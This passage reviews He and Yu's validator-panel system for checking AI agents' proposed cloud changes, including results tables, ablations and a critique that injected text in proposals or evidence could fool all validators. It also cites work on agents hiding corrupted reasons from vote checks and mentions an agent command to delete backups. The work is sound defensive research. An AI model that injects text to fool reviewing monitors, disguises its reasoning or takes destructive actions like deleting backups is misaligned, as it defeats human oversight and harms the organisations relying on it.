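He and Yu's Semantic Quorum Assurance is meant to stop commands like the one to delete the backups. Instead of changing a company's cloud systems directly, an agent submits a precise description of the change and a signed record of the evidence behind it. A panel of reviewing agents, called validators, then votes on whether the change is safe.

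The panel differs from an ordinary vote in several ways. Validators run on different model families and have different specialities, such as security, databases or backups. The system estimates from past cases how often each pair of validators fails together, and doesn't put two on the same panel if their failures are too highly correlated. It weights votes by each validator's record rather than its reported confidence. A specialist whose field is critical to the change can veto it. Riskier changes need larger panels, from two validators up to seven, and a higher threshold for approval.

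Validators can only read and vote. A separate program, the execution gate, makes the change after it checks the signatures and independently determines which validators should have been on the panel. This prevents a dishonest coordinator from substituting more lenient validators.

He and Yu wrote 500 scenarios, using 100 to calibrate the system and 400 to test it. The table covers the 370 test scenarios that were clearly safe or unsafe, each run five times.

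| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent reviews its own plan | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full system | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Full system without the diversity rules | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Full system without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Full system with generic roles instead of specialists | 14.8% | 15.1% |

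The fall from 18.5% to 0.3%, or only about two approvals in 600 unsafe trials, is large, but an agent that reviews its own plan is a weak baseline. The panel of copies is a more useful comparison because it had as many members as the full system's panels. It did no better than the single agent, as expected if copies make the same errors. Its poor result may come partly from the small, fast model it ran on rather than from the lack of variety.

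The specialist roles seem to have mattered a great deal. With generic roles, the panel approved far more unsafe changes and rejected more safe ones. A validator told to protect backups will check whether a deletion destroys the last backup, which a general reviewer may not think to do. The scenarios suit this design, since He and Yu generated them from templates for the same kinds of work that the specialists cover. Real changes may go wrong in ways that no specialist is told to check for.

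He and Yu also simulated what would happen if validators failed together more often. The system approved 0.8% of unsafe changes when the correlation between their failures was 0.5, and 8.4% when it was 1.

### Reviewers that read the attacker's text

Validators have to read a proposed change and its evidence to judge it, and either may contain text that an attacker wrote. He and Yu list this among the threats to their system, and answer that one fooled validator doesn't carry enough weight to get a change approved. That helps if the text fools only one validator, but they all read the same proposal and evidence, so the same text could fool several.

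The 0.3% figure provides no evidence about such an attack, because the unsafe scenarios are operational mistakes, such as opening a database to the whole internet. The simulation with a correlation of 1 provides none either, because it assumes that validators fail together but no more often than usual. A successful injection also makes each validator more likely to fail, and a text that always fooled all of them would always get the change approved.

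Using different models helps less against injection than against ordinary mistakes, because an attack that works on the most resistant model often works on the others too, as the 2026 injection competition showed. Attackers can also test their text on several models before sending it, whereas hallucinations aren't designed to fool other models.

Checking the reasons behind each vote doesn't solve this either. Haoran Xu and colleagues tried to filter out agents that voted with the honest majority but gave corrupted reasons. When agents explained themselves in free text, honest explanations varied so much that 90% of the more evasive attacks fell within the normal range. The protocol also didn't stop poisoned evidence.

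Validators are more useful when they have information that the attacker couldn't write. In He and Yu's system, the control software itself collects data on the current state of the infrastructure and gives it to each validator. The equivalent in the invoice system is the exact lookup, which compares the proposed account number with the company's own record for the supplier and would be more useful than many reviewers rereading the email.

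A panel of models makes more sense for questions that can't be answered by checking a record, such as whether 40 hours is a reasonable charge for the work described in an invoice. But the models would all have to rely on the supplier's description of the work, so they could all be misled by it.
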